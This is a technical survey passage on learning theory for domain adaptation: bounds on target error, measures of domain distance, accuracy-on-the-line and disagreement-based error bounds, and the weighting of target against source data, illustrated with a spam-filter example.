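Since λ can't be measured, engineers have concentrated on the terms that can be. Many systems train a neural network to turn each input into a new description, called a representation, with the aim of making source and target representations indistinguishable. In the domain-adversarial method of Ganin and co-workers, a second network is trained to tell the two domains apart while the first is trained to make it fail. Training reduces both the source error and the divergence, and engineers hope the target error will fall too.

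*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that a representation can make the source and target domains identical without allowing accurate predictions on the target. Mapping every input to the same point does this, but the high source error would reveal the problem. The paper therefore constructs a case in which the source error is zero and the target error is still high.

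Suppose the source is uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, with the correct label 1 above −½ and 0 elsewhere, and the target is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, with the correct label 1 below 3/2 and 0 elsewhere. The rule "1 between −½ and 3/2" is right about every input in both domains, so for the class of interval rules λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that any rule achieves, is 0. Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so no measure of distance between their inputs can detect a difference. But the label is now 1 in the upper half of the interval for the source and in the lower half for the target. For example, the source input −0.3, labeled 1, and the target input 1.7, labeled 0, both become 0.7. Every rule on the new interval is wrong about each point in exactly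 one of the domains, so its source and target errors add up to 1. A rule with source error 0 therefore has target error 1, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

The bound still holds after the mapping, at 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. It was also 1 before the mapping, because some intervals contain all of the source and none of the target, which makes the half-divergence 1. The mapping has moved the whole 1 from a measurable term to one that nobody can measure without target labels. An engineer who tracks the measurable terms would conclude that the problem had gone away. The engineer would also have no reason to prefer a better mapping, such as one that replaces each target input *x* by 2 − *x*. That mapping would match the domains just as perfectly and keep the source error at 0, but the labels would agree, so the target error would be 0 too.

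Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the errors of any method of this kind when the two domains have different proportions of each label. If the match is perfect, a rule that works on the representation must call the same share *r* of messages spam in both domains. If 30% of the group's mail is spam, the source error is at least the gap between *r* and 0.3. If 70% of the new user's mail is spam, the target error is at least the gap between *r* and 0.7. Whatever *r* is, the two errors add up to at least 0.4, so a filter that is perfect on the group's mail is wrong on at least 40% of the new user's. In their theorem, a closer match between the domains raises the lower limit on the sum of the two errors. The theorem doesn't explain the example with the intervals, where half of the inputs have the label 1 in both domains but the inputs that have each label differ.

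Such failures also happen outside constructed examples. Zhao and colleagues mention that the method had failed to transfer digit recognition from MNIST (handwritten digits) to SVHN (photographed house numbers). *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) attributes the mistake to the way engineers cite the theory. The standard bounds hold for a fixed representation and do not account for information that a mapping destroys. The paper also argues that good adaptation often requires far less than complete invariance.

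### Learners that may refuse

If no learner can succeed on every target, we can let a learner refuse some of them. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either returns a rule or refuses. If the learner returns a rule, that rule must with high probability have low target error, whatever the distribution of the target's inputs (soundness). If the target's inputs have the same distribution as the source's, the learner must with high probability return a rule (completeness), which rules out a learner that always refuses.

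Thresholds on a line illustrate how a learner can decide when to refuse if λ is 0, so that one rule is right everywhere. Suppose that in the provider's labelled sample every input up to 0.499 has the label 0 and every input from 0.501 has the label 1. The true threshold then lies between these two numbers, so the correct label of any input outside this gap is certain, wherever the target's inputs may be. The provider only has to count how many of the new inputs fall inside the gap. The learner accepts if few do, in which case their share limits its target error, and refuses if many do. In the earlier example with a target uniform from 0.1 to 1.1, about 0.2% of the inputs fall inside the gap, whereas the half-divergence alone added 0.1 to the Ben-David bound.

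The uncertain region is harder to deal with when there are many features, and Klivans and colleagues rely mostly on comparing averages. The learner computes the average of every feature and of every product of up to 2*k* features in both domains, and refuses if any of these averages differ noticeably between the two. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the labelled source data and uses the polynomial's sign as its rule. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages the learner has checked. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the source must therefore nearly agree on the target. The rules to be learned need not be polynomials, but each must lie between two polynomials that are close together on the source.

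The new learners improve on the older bounds in computing time. All known ways of calculating the divergence exactly take exponential time, even for weighted-word rules. The new learners avoid that calculation, but they assume a lot about the source. In the table, *d* is the number of features, ε is the error allowed beyond the part that depends on λ, O( ) omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic ones.

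| Rules | Distribution of source inputs | λ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums with a threshold of 0 | Log-concave (a bell-shaped family) | any | polynomial in *d* and 1/ε |
| Weighted sums with any threshold | Gaussian | 0 | *d*^O(log 1/ε) |
| Weighted sums with any threshold | Gaussian, or uniform on yes-or-no features | any | *d*^Õ(1/ε²) |
| *l* weighted sums that must all pass | Gaussian, or uniform on yes-or-no features | any | *d*^Õ(*l*⁶/ε²) |
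| Decision trees of size *s* | Uniform on yes-or-no features | any | *d*^O(log(*s*/ε)) |

Word counts in email are neither Gaussian nor uniform, so none of these results applies directly to the provider. The running times can also be impractically long. For ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, and with 1,600 features, 1,600 raised to a power of that order has more than a thousand digits. For some classes no such learner can be practical. Klivans and colleagues prove that for monotone rules, where switching a feature on never turns a 1 into a 0, any learner needs at least 2^(0.04*d*) examples from one domain or the other, even if λ is 0. For a thousand features that is about a trillion examples.

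The soundness condition also depends on λ, since when λ is not 0, an accepted rule has a target error of at most some multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues show that a dependence of this kind is unavoidable, using an argument similar to the one about even and odd numbers. By completeness, the learner must accept when the target has the same inputs as the source and the labels agree. If every target label is reversed, the learner receives the same data, so it accepts again and returns a rule that is wrong about nearly everything. This breaks no condition, because λ is 1. They call the case contrived and say that no useful notion of learning could cope with it. But a user who disagrees only about newsletters is a realistic case, and would pass the test in the same way.

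The multiple of λ in the error bound matters in practice. The general theorem for the method of averages gives 32λ + ε, which guarantees nothing once λ reaches about 0.03. Computing the divergence exactly lowers the bound to 2λ + ε but takes exponential time. Later work proved a bound of λ + opt + ε for efficient learners, where opt is the lowest source error in the class. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and regression, again with error bounds in terms of opt and λ. When the source inputs are bounded, its algorithms run as fast as the best known ones for learning without shift.

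Completeness guarantees only that the learner accepts when the two domains match, which is of limited use to a provider whose users all differ a little. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) includes learners that also tolerate a small difference θ between the domains, for decision trees built from weighted-sum rules among others. The error limit for these learners is λ + opt + 4√θ + ε. A tolerance of 0.01 adds 0.4 to the limit, a large increase for a target that is almost the same as the source. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) applies the method of averages to rules that depend on only a few directions in the data. As in the earlier work, the learner accepts or refuses the target population as a whole, so the provider gets one decision for all of the new user's mail and no warning about particular messages.

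*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that without special assumptions about the source inputs, learning weighted-sum rules in this way is computationally at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if no input lies close to the boundary between the labels. An efficient learner exists if, before receiving the target inputs, it can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proves that for weighted sums with Gaussian inputs, a broad family of algorithms, including gradient descent, needs time at least *d* to a power proportional to 1/ε.

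Stavropoulos also tightens the guarantee itself. With S and T as in the proof of the Ben-David bound, he takes, for a given rule h, the largest value over all f in H of

T(h, f) − S(f)

and calls it the shift multiaccuracy error of h. Both terms can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If h* is the ideal joint hypothesis, then

T(h) ≤ T(h, h*) + T(h*) = [T(h, h*) − S(h*)] + S(h*) + T(h*)

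The bracket is at most the shift multiaccuracy error, and the other two terms add up to λ. So the target error is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ, with no separate terms for the source error and the divergence.

In the threshold example from the previous section, the provider guesses 0.55, the true source threshold is 0.5, and the shift multiaccuracy error is 0.05. If the target has the same true threshold as the source, λ is 0 and the limit is 0.05, which equals the actual target error, while the Ben-David bound was 0.15. If the target's true threshold is 0.7, the limit is 0.25, compared with 0.35 from the Ben-David bound and an actual error of 0.15. The provider can measure only 0.05 of this limit. The other 0.2 is λ, whose value the provider has to assume.

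## Which measure of distance predicts how well a finding carries over?

A provider who assumes a value for λ still has to choose how to measure the distance between the domains. This choice can change the bound greatly. In the first example below, two defensible measures give upper bounds of 0.905 and 0.05 on the same rule's target error.

### Carrying over has a direction

Let the source be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target uniform on the interval from 0 to 0.1, and let any input that occurs in both have the same correct label in each. The rules are again thresholds, the true threshold is 0.05, and the provider guessed 0.055. The guess is wrong on inputs between 0.05 and 0.055, which gives a source error of 0.005 and a target error of 0.05.

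The two domains differ most on the interval from 0 to 0.1, which has probability 1 in the target and 0.1 in the source. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 0.9, and with λ at 0 the Ben-David bound on target error is 0.905. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. Every input between 0 and 0.1 is ten times as likely in the target as in the source, and inputs above 0.1 never occur in the target, so any set of inputs a rule gets wrong is at most ten times as probable in the target. A source error of 0.005 limits the target error to 0.05, which is the guess's actual target error.

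With the domains swapped, the evidence comes from the narrow interval and the conclusion concerns the wide one. Suppose the true threshold is 1, so practically every input has the label 0. A guessed threshold of 0.1 makes no mistakes in the source but is wrong on 90% of the target. The half-divergence is still 0.9, and this time the bound of 0.9 is exact.

The HΔH-divergence is the same in both directions because it is the size of a difference, and swapping the domains only changes the sign. But transfer from the wide interval to the narrow one is easy, while transfer the other way can fail almost completely. If we add the same allowance to the source error in both directions, it has to be at least 0.9 here, because one direction needs that much. More data or a better estimate of the divergence would not lower this minimum.

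### Density ratios

The number 10 in the example is a density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is in the target than in the source. If W is the largest density ratio over all inputs, then under covariate shift every rule satisfies

T(h) ≤ W · S(h)

If some labels differ between the domains, we have to add the probability, in the target, that an input's label differs.

In the spam example, one invented user agrees with the group about every message, but half of this user's mail is newsletters, compared with a tenth of the group's. A newsletter is five times as likely in this user's mail, and a personal message about 0.56 times as likely. The largest ratio is 5, so a filter that is wrong on 2% of the group's mail is wrong on at most 10% of this user's. The actual error was 6%, and the limit from the L1 distance was 82%. Multiplying by the ratio also works well when the source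 error is very small. With a ratio of 10, a source error of one in a hundred thousand becomes at most one in ten thousand. If the bound added a divergence instead, the divergence would usually be much larger than the error.

The bound is useful only if the source domain includes every kind of input found in the target. Suppose one message in a thousand in the new user's inbox is of a kind the group never receives. The largest density ratio is then infinite and the bound is vacuous, although those messages can add at most 0.001 to the target error. (The provider can fix this by setting those messages aside, applying the ratio to the rest, and adding 0.001 to the resulting bound.) When the source is the even numbers and the target is the odd numbers, the ratio is infinite for every target input, although a threshold learned on even numbers works almost perfectly on odd ones. The density ratio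 compares the domains input by input, without regard to which rules are under consideration.

The raw density ratio is also highly susceptible to estimation error, as Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) warn in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, although their own method assumes overlap. Instead of covariate shift, they assume that the target lies within chosen distances of both the source and an artificial domain that combines the target's inputs with the source's labels. This allows the labels to change somewhat, but they acknowledge that the unlabelled target sample cannot confirm this assumption either.

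### Transfer exponents

Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, define a measure that has a direction, as the density ratio does, and that also takes account of the hypothesis class. They work with excess error, which is a rule's error minus the lowest error that any rule in H achieves in the same domain. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant C, every rule in H satisfies

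(target excess error)^ρ ≤ C · (source excess error)

When ρ = 1, the target excess error is at most a fixed multiple of the source excess error. In the first example, ρ is 1 and C is 10, so the upper bound is again 0.05.

A larger exponent means slower transfer. Suppose the target is uniform from 0 to 1 and the true threshold is 0, so that every input has the label 1. Suppose the source has the density 2*x* on the same interval, so inputs near 0 are rare. A threshold *t* is wrong on the inputs below *t*, so its source error is *t*² and its target error is *t*, which gives an exponent of 2. The target error goes to 0 as the source error does, but more slowly, and a rule with a source error of 0.0001 has a target error of 0.01. The density-ratio bound is vacuous here because the ratio, 1/(2*x*), grows without limit near 0. The Ben-David bound can never fall below 0.25, because the half-divergence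 is 0.25. When the labels contain no noise, Hanneke and Kpotufe's results make *n* source examples worth roughly *n*^(1/ρ) target examples, where ρ is the exponent, so for an exponent of 2, ten thousand source examples are worth about a hundred target examples.

If we swap these two domains, a threshold with source error *t* has target error *t*². The evidence then carries over better than one might have hoped, since a source error of 0.01 means a target error of 0.0001. Hanneke and Kpotufe call such cases super-transfer. They can arise when the source contains many inputs close to the boundary between the labels, where examples are most informative.

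Taking the divergence's maximum only over rules that do well on the source works in the first example but not in the case of super-transfer. In the first example, the source and target errors differ by at most 0.045 among thresholds with a source error of at most 0.005, which gives the correct limit of 0.05. In the case of super-transfer, the two errors differ by up to 0.0099 among rules with a source error of at most 0.01, so the limit is about 0.02, some two hundred times the actual target error.

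Transfer exponents also need an assumption about labels. The basic theory assumes that the best rule for the source is also the best for the target. Without that assumption, the limit rises by the target excess error of the source's best rule, which depends on target labels just as λ does. The exponent also depends on what the best rule is, even when the inputs stay the same. In the earlier example of a narrow source and a wide target, if the true threshold is 0.05, the target error of any threshold is at most 1.9 times its source error, and transfer is easy. If the true threshold is 1, no exponent exists, because a rule with no source error can have a target error of 0.9. Hanneke and Kpotufe design learning procedures that do well without an estimate of the exponent, but describe them as theoretical. The exponent helps to explain when transfer works, but a provider would struggle to report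 its value for a particular inbox.

### Other losses and single rules

Other researchers kept the additive form of the Ben-David bound and repaired different faults. The HΔH-divergence only counts whether two rules disagree. For a program that predicts a rating from one to five stars, two rules might differ on every review, but only by a hundredth of a star. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore define the discrepancy, which replaces the probability of disagreement by the average loss between two rules, for any loss function one likes:

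disc = the largest value, over all pairs h and g in H, of | average loss between h and g in the source − the same average in the target |

When the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy equals half the HΔH-divergence. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't help with the first example. But Mansour and colleagues estimate it with allowances based on Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension. Rademacher complexity measures how well the rules in a class can match random labels on the observed inputs, so the allowance can be smaller when the data are easier than the worst case.

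They also prove a different bound. If h_S is the best rule in H for the source and h_T the best for the target, then

T(h) ≤ T(h_T) + S(h, h_S) + disc + S(h_S, h_T)

If H contains a single rule that is wrong on 20% of inputs in both domains, the new bound is 0.2 plus the discrepancy. The Ben-David bound is 0.6 plus the discrepancy, because it counts the rule's error three times. But the Ben-David bound is at least as tight when some rule in H makes no mistakes on the source. In that case, S(h, h_S) equals S(h), and S(h_S, h_T) equals the source error of h_T. The new bound then contains the sum of h_T's source and target errors, which is never smaller than λ. In both bounds, the terms that involve the best target rule can't be estimated without target labels.

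Engineers who train networks to make two domains look alike often justify this with the Ben-David bound, but the original method reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is one of the f-divergences, each of which averages some function of the ratio between the two domains' densities. Starting from this mismatch between theory and practice, Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove a bound for the whole family in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*. It has the familiar form of source error plus a divergence term plus λ, and the Ben-David divergence is a special case.

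This generality has drawbacks. Their definition of an f-divergence takes the density of the source relative to the target, so it requires that the target cover the source, which is the opposite of what the density ratio needs. In the first example, the full Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore infinite in the direction where transfer is easy and only about 2.3 in the direction where it can fail. The bound uses a smaller version restricted to the hypothesis class H, which stays finite. But with Pearson's χ², another f-divergence, this version counts a disagreement in the target 1.25 times as much as one in the source. If H contains the opposite of the rule in question, the divergence term is then 0.25 even when the two domains are identical.

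The same paper offers a more useful way to tighten the Ben-David bound, which takes the maximum over all pairs of rules. A provider needs a limit only for the filter it has already trained, so it can hold that filter fixed and take the maximum over the other rule in the pair. For the guess of 0.055 in the first example, this lowers the allowance from 0.9 to 0.495.

| Measure | Value in the first example | Limit on the target error of the guess | Assumption behind the limit |
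|---|---|---|---|
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.9 | 0.905 | λ is 0 |
| Discrepancy | 0.9 | 0.905 | The best target rule is perfect and agrees with the best source rule on the source |
| Discrepancy for the one rule | 0.495 | 0.5 | λ is 0 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 0.05 | Covariate shift, and the source covers the target |
| Transfer exponent | ρ = 1, C = 10 | 0.05 | One rule is best, and perfect, in both domains |

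The example is built so that all of these assumptions hold. On real data, each is at least partly a claim about target labels.

### Distances and errors in product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues tested how a measured distance relates to real errors on Amazon reviews of five types of product: apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and discarded those with three. They had 1,600 labelled reviews of each type. Apparel was always the target, and the other types were the sources. They estimated the distance, as in 2006, from the error of a linear classifier trained to tell the source's reviews from apparel reviews.

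Error on apparel reviews rose with the distance of the source, and the researchers conclude that the distance correlates well with the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another. For books and DVDs, however, the distance alone was well above ½, the error of tossing a coin for each review, so the bound could not guarantee better than chance. The term that allows for the limited labelled sample was also large. In their simplified formula it is √(1,601/*m*) for *m* labelled source reviews, which is about 1 when *m* is 1,600. They say that their plots of the bound are not stand-ins for the true error.

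The experiment therefore supports using the distance to rank sources. A firm classifying apparel reviews would have reason to avoid the sources that a classifier can most easily tell apart from apparel. This support is limited because the experiment compares only four distances, from four sources to one target. The ranking also assumes that the rules do about equally well on their sources, which was not true of the random projection in the 2006 experiment.

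Neural networks make the numerical problem worse because they are far more flexible than weighted-word rules. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) computed the existing bounds that looked most promising on image classification tasks and found them all vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the allowances for finite samples, especially their interaction with the measure of distance. Combining the bounds with PAC-Bayes analysis, which replaces the size of the whole class of models with a measure of how far training has moved from a starting point, greatly improved them. Better accounting for uncertainty in the data therefore reduces part of the looseness, but it cannot remove the part that comes from protecting against every target at the same distance.

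### Straight lines between source and target accuracy

While theorists worked on the bounds, other researchers measured the accuracy of many models on pairs of domains. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on a source and plotted each model's accuracy on new source data against its accuracy on data from a target. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression to convolutional networks and transformers. In most cases the points fell close to a straight line other than the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal.

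Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this work as an evaluation of more than 100,000 models on more than 60 shifts. But the 2021 paper reports more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations of those models and of snapshots saved during their training, so the number of separately trained models is probably closer to 3,000.

The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. On a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 80% source accuracy would have 72% target accuracy, one with 95% would have 87.5%, and one with 99% would have 95%. For some of the pairs, the table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the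 line accounts for.

| Source and target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and a later re-creation of the test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10, and images of the same ten kinds from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet photographs, and a re-creation of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013, and from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
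| Animal photographs from some camera traps, and from others: models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same: models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On the pairs of domains where the researchers checked, training a model for longer, giving it more source data or changing its size moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, not off it. Target accuracy was very predictable from source accuracy but quite different from it, a pattern that a bound built on a divergence cannot describe. Such a bound limits how far target accuracy may be from source accuracy, so it can make target accuracy predictable only when the limit is tight enough to make the two nearly equal.

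Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such lines arise. Each input is a long list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped cloud. The two labels have clouds with opposite centres, μ and −μ, and the same spread σ. A rule adds up the numbers with weights θ and predicts one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Its accuracy on the probit scale is then

(θ · μ) / (σ |θ|)

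where |θ| is the length of the list of weights, taken as a vector. In the target, the centre shrinks or grows by a factor α and moves by an amount β in a random direction Δ, and the spread changes by a factor γ. Substituting the new centre and spread gives the probit accuracy in the target:

(α/γ) · (probit accuracy in the source) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ · Δ)/|θ|

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on how closely the random direction Δ lines up with the weights. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given weight vector, so the term is close to zero. With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, it is below 0.005 with 95% confidence, which is about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

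The derivation needs Δ to be independent of θ. The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, or if a model has seen other data that contain information about the shift. The derivation also needs the spread in the target to have the same shape as the spread in the source. Miller and colleagues tested this condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the images.

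The clearest exception in their data is Camelyon17, a set of small tissue patches from breast cancer patients. Models must classify each patch as containing a tumour or not, and the target patches come from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy in the source hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance for two labels, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A wide limit on target error would have held for these models, whereas a linear fit from the photograph collections would have given badly wrong predictions for many of them.

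*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. The model with the best source accuracy would then tend to be among the worst on the target.

The Ben-David bound holds for every pair of domains with a given λ, including pairs nobody has examined, but the limit it gives is usually too high to use. The linear trend gives a precise prediction, but the reason to believe it for a new pair is that it held for many earlier pairs, so the strength of that evidence depends on whether the new shift resembles the earlier ones. Resemblance is hard to judge beforehand. Few people would have guessed that adding fog to CIFAR-10 images preserves the line (R² = 0.99) and that adding plain random noise destroys it.

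### Agreement between models

Fitting the line requires target labels, which the provider lacks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) showed how to estimate the line for neural networks without them. The agreement of two networks is the share of inputs for which they predict the same label, so the provider can measure it in both domains without labels. Where the accuracies of networks fall on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The provider can therefore fit the line to the agreements and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. Suppose that pairs of networks that agree on 80% of source inputs agree on 72% of target inputs, and pairs that agree on 95% in the source agree on 87.5% in the target. A network with 90% accuracy in the source should then have about 81.5% in the target. If the agreements don't fall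 on a line, the provider knows not to use the method.

In the paper's tests, this method predicted target accuracy better than earlier methods did. The paper does not claim that the pattern is universal, and the matching slopes appeared to be specific to neural networks. The impossibility results from the previous section also apply. The method predicts the same accuracy for the user who agrees with the group and for the dissenter, because their inboxes look alike.

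An older theory explains why agreement might reveal accuracy. If models are calibrated as a group, the disagreement between them equals their error. Calibrated here means, roughly, that the models are right on 80% of the inputs to which they jointly give 80% confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, checked this condition on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and on microscope images of cells. Calibration failed on both, and much more badly on the cells. Yet agreement predicted the order of performance well, with a rank correlation of 0.926 for the renditions and 0.979 for the cells. The method evidently works for some reason other than the one the theory gives, which leaves no known condition to check before relying on it. A high rank correlation also concerns only the order of the accuracies, so the predicted values could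 still all be too high.

### Limits from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to combine the virtues of the two approaches. They start from the trained classifier h, whose target error they want to limit, and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the source inputs and disagree with it on the target inputs as often as possible. For a critic g, they call T(h, g) − S(h, g) the disagreement discrepancy. If the critic's predictions were the correct labels, this would be exactly the amount by which the target error of h exceeds its source error. They assume that the correct labels produce no larger a discrepancy than the critic does. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

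T(h) ≤ S(h) + [T(h, g) − S(h, g)] + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ]

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs kept aside for the test, and the other terms on the right are the values measured on those inputs.

With 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.03, while the corresponding term in the Ben-David bound for weighted-word rules was about 7. The square root is smaller because h and g are fixed before anything is measured on the held-out inputs, so the allowance covers one comparison instead of every pair of rules in the class.

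The assumption about the critic replaces λ. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from the sampling terms, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so the theorem's conclusion is no stronger than its assumption. The assumption's merit is that people can judge whether it is plausible. They argue that if every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source would give the classifier a low target error, then a low target error is more likely than a very complicated true labelling. The assumption fails for target B in the example of the even and odd numbers, where every odd number has the label 1. The best critic among the thresholds achieves a discrepancy of only 0.01 against the rule "always 0", so the bound is about 0.01 although the rule is wrong on the whole target.

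They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including satellite and medical images, and compared it with four methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. The table gives results for ordinary training and for other training methods that do not use an adversary to make the domains look alike. "Average miss" is the average difference between predicted and true error, and "covered" is the share of shifts on which the true error did not exceed the prediction.

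| Method | Average miss | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 17% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 26% |
| Disagreement bound, critic uses all the network's features | 0.281 | 100% |
| Disagreement bound, critic uses only the final class scores | 0.150 | 99% |
| The same, without the square root | 0.083 | 76% |

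An estimate that was as likely to be too high as too low would cover about half of the shifts. The four confidence methods cover between 12% and 30%, so they tend to overestimate accuracy, and they do so by more as the true accuracy falls. The disagreement bound is further off on average, but it nearly always underestimates accuracy, and it remained below 1 even where accuracy dropped by 70%. The confidence methods would suit someone choosing among twenty models for a photo album, where a smaller average miss matters more, while the disagreement bound would suit someone deciding whether to use a model on patients, where coverage matters more.

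The failures came where Rosenfeld and Garg expected them. Training with an adversary that makes the domains hard to tell apart also makes it hard for any critic to behave differently on them, so the measured discrepancy is small whether or not the classifier is right. For networks trained this way, coverage fell to 75% with the final class scores and was between 2% and 18% with the confidence methods.

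The search for the critic has another weakness. Nobody can find the best critic exactly, so the method maximises a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that some substitutes lead to critics that fall short of the largest discrepancy. The resulting bound looks tighter, but the true error can exceed it. A poor search also makes estimates of the HΔH-divergence too low. The paper repeats Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with a different substitute and extends them to target data chosen by an adversary.

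Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. For language, Miller collected new test sets for SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, using passages from other kinds of text. The question-answering models on the public leaderboard all did worse on the new passages, but their new scores were almost a linear function of their old ones, so their ranking mostly stayed the same. Those models date from 2020 or earlier. Current language models are pretrained on far broader collections of text, and broad pretraining sometimes moved the image models off the linear trend.

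*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses the internal workings of newer language models to predict whether a model's answer to a particular question is correct, including on unfamiliar kinds of input. The researchers look for the mechanism behind the answers by taking an internal representation computed for one input, inserting it while the model processes another, and counting how often the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. This gives a forecast for each answer, whereas the methods above give one for a whole domain. The paper does not test whether a line fitted to earlier language models holds for the next one, or whether a critic's disagreement limits a language model's error.

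## How much do a few target cases, or a chain of intermediate ones, help?

Suppose the new user starts marking messages as spam or good by hand. These labels give the learner information about the user's judgments that the unlabelled mail could not. The second half of the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues covers this case, in which the learner has many labelled messages from the group and a few from the user.

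The simplest way to use a few marked messages is to test the existing filter on them. The provider chose the filter before the user marked anything, so the ordinary guarantee applies with a class of one rule, and the ln |H| term is 0. With 100 marked messages, the measured error is within 0.14 of the filter's true error for this user, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 it is within 0.04. This guarantee doesn't depend on the divergence, λ or the VC dimension. The filter will make about two mistakes in 100 messages for a user who shares the group's opinions, and about ten for the dissenter who reverses every newsletter, so 100 marked messages will usually be enough to tell the two users apart. The marked messages must be a random sample of the inbox, not only the ones that annoy the user.

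### Weighing target cases against source cases

The provider can also train on the new labels. Ben-David and colleagues study a learner that picks the rule in H with the lowest value of

α × (error on the target sample) + (1 − α) × (error on the source sample)

The learner ignores the user's verdicts when α = 0 and the group's mail when α = 1. With m_T labelled target cases and m_S labelled source cases, setting α = m_T/(m_T + m_S) gives every message equal weight.

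The bound for this learner follows from the earlier one. Write E(h) for the weighted true error, αT(h) + (1 − α)S(h), and A for the half-divergence plus λ, together with the allowance for estimating the divergence from samples. The source and target errors of any rule in H differ by at most A, and only a share 1 − α of E(h) comes from the source, so E(h) and T(h) differ by at most (1 − α)A. Let *e* be the largest gap between the weighted error of any rule and its estimate from the samples. Let ĥ be the rule the learner picks and h_T the best rule for the target. Then

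T(ĥ) ≤ E(ĥ) + (1 − α)A ≤ (sample error of ĥ) + *e* + (1 − α)A

On the weighted sample ĥ does at least as well as h_T, so we can put the sample error of h_T in place of that of ĥ. Going back from the sample error of h_T to its target error costs another *e* and another (1 − α)A:

T(ĥ) ≤ T(h_T) + 2*e* + 2(1 − α)A

As in the earlier bounds, the gap *e* depends on the VC dimension *d* and the amount of data. It also depends on α, because an average in which some cases weigh much more than others is noisier than one in which all count equally. If we drop the constants and logarithms and divide by 2, the amount by which the target error of ĥ can exceed that of h_T is

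√*d* · √[ α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ] + (1 − α)A

To find the best α, start from α = 1 and move a little weight to the source data. Each unit of weight moved adds A to the second term and takes √(*d*/m_T) off the first. The noise in the source sample hardly matters at this point, because it enters through the square of a tiny weight. Moving weight therefore pays only if √(*d*/m_T) is greater than A, which means that m_T is less than *d*/A². Once the provider has *d*/A² target cases, any amount of source data is useless, even an infinite amount. The target cases alone then leave less uncertainty than the distance between the domains would add. Below that number, setting the slope to zero gives the best weight:

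α = [m_T/(m_T + m_S)] · [1 + m_S/√( (*d*/A²)(m_T + m_S) − m_T m_S )]

The first factor is the target's share of the pooled cases. The second increases the weight on target cases to account for their distance from the source, and it equals 1 when A is 0.

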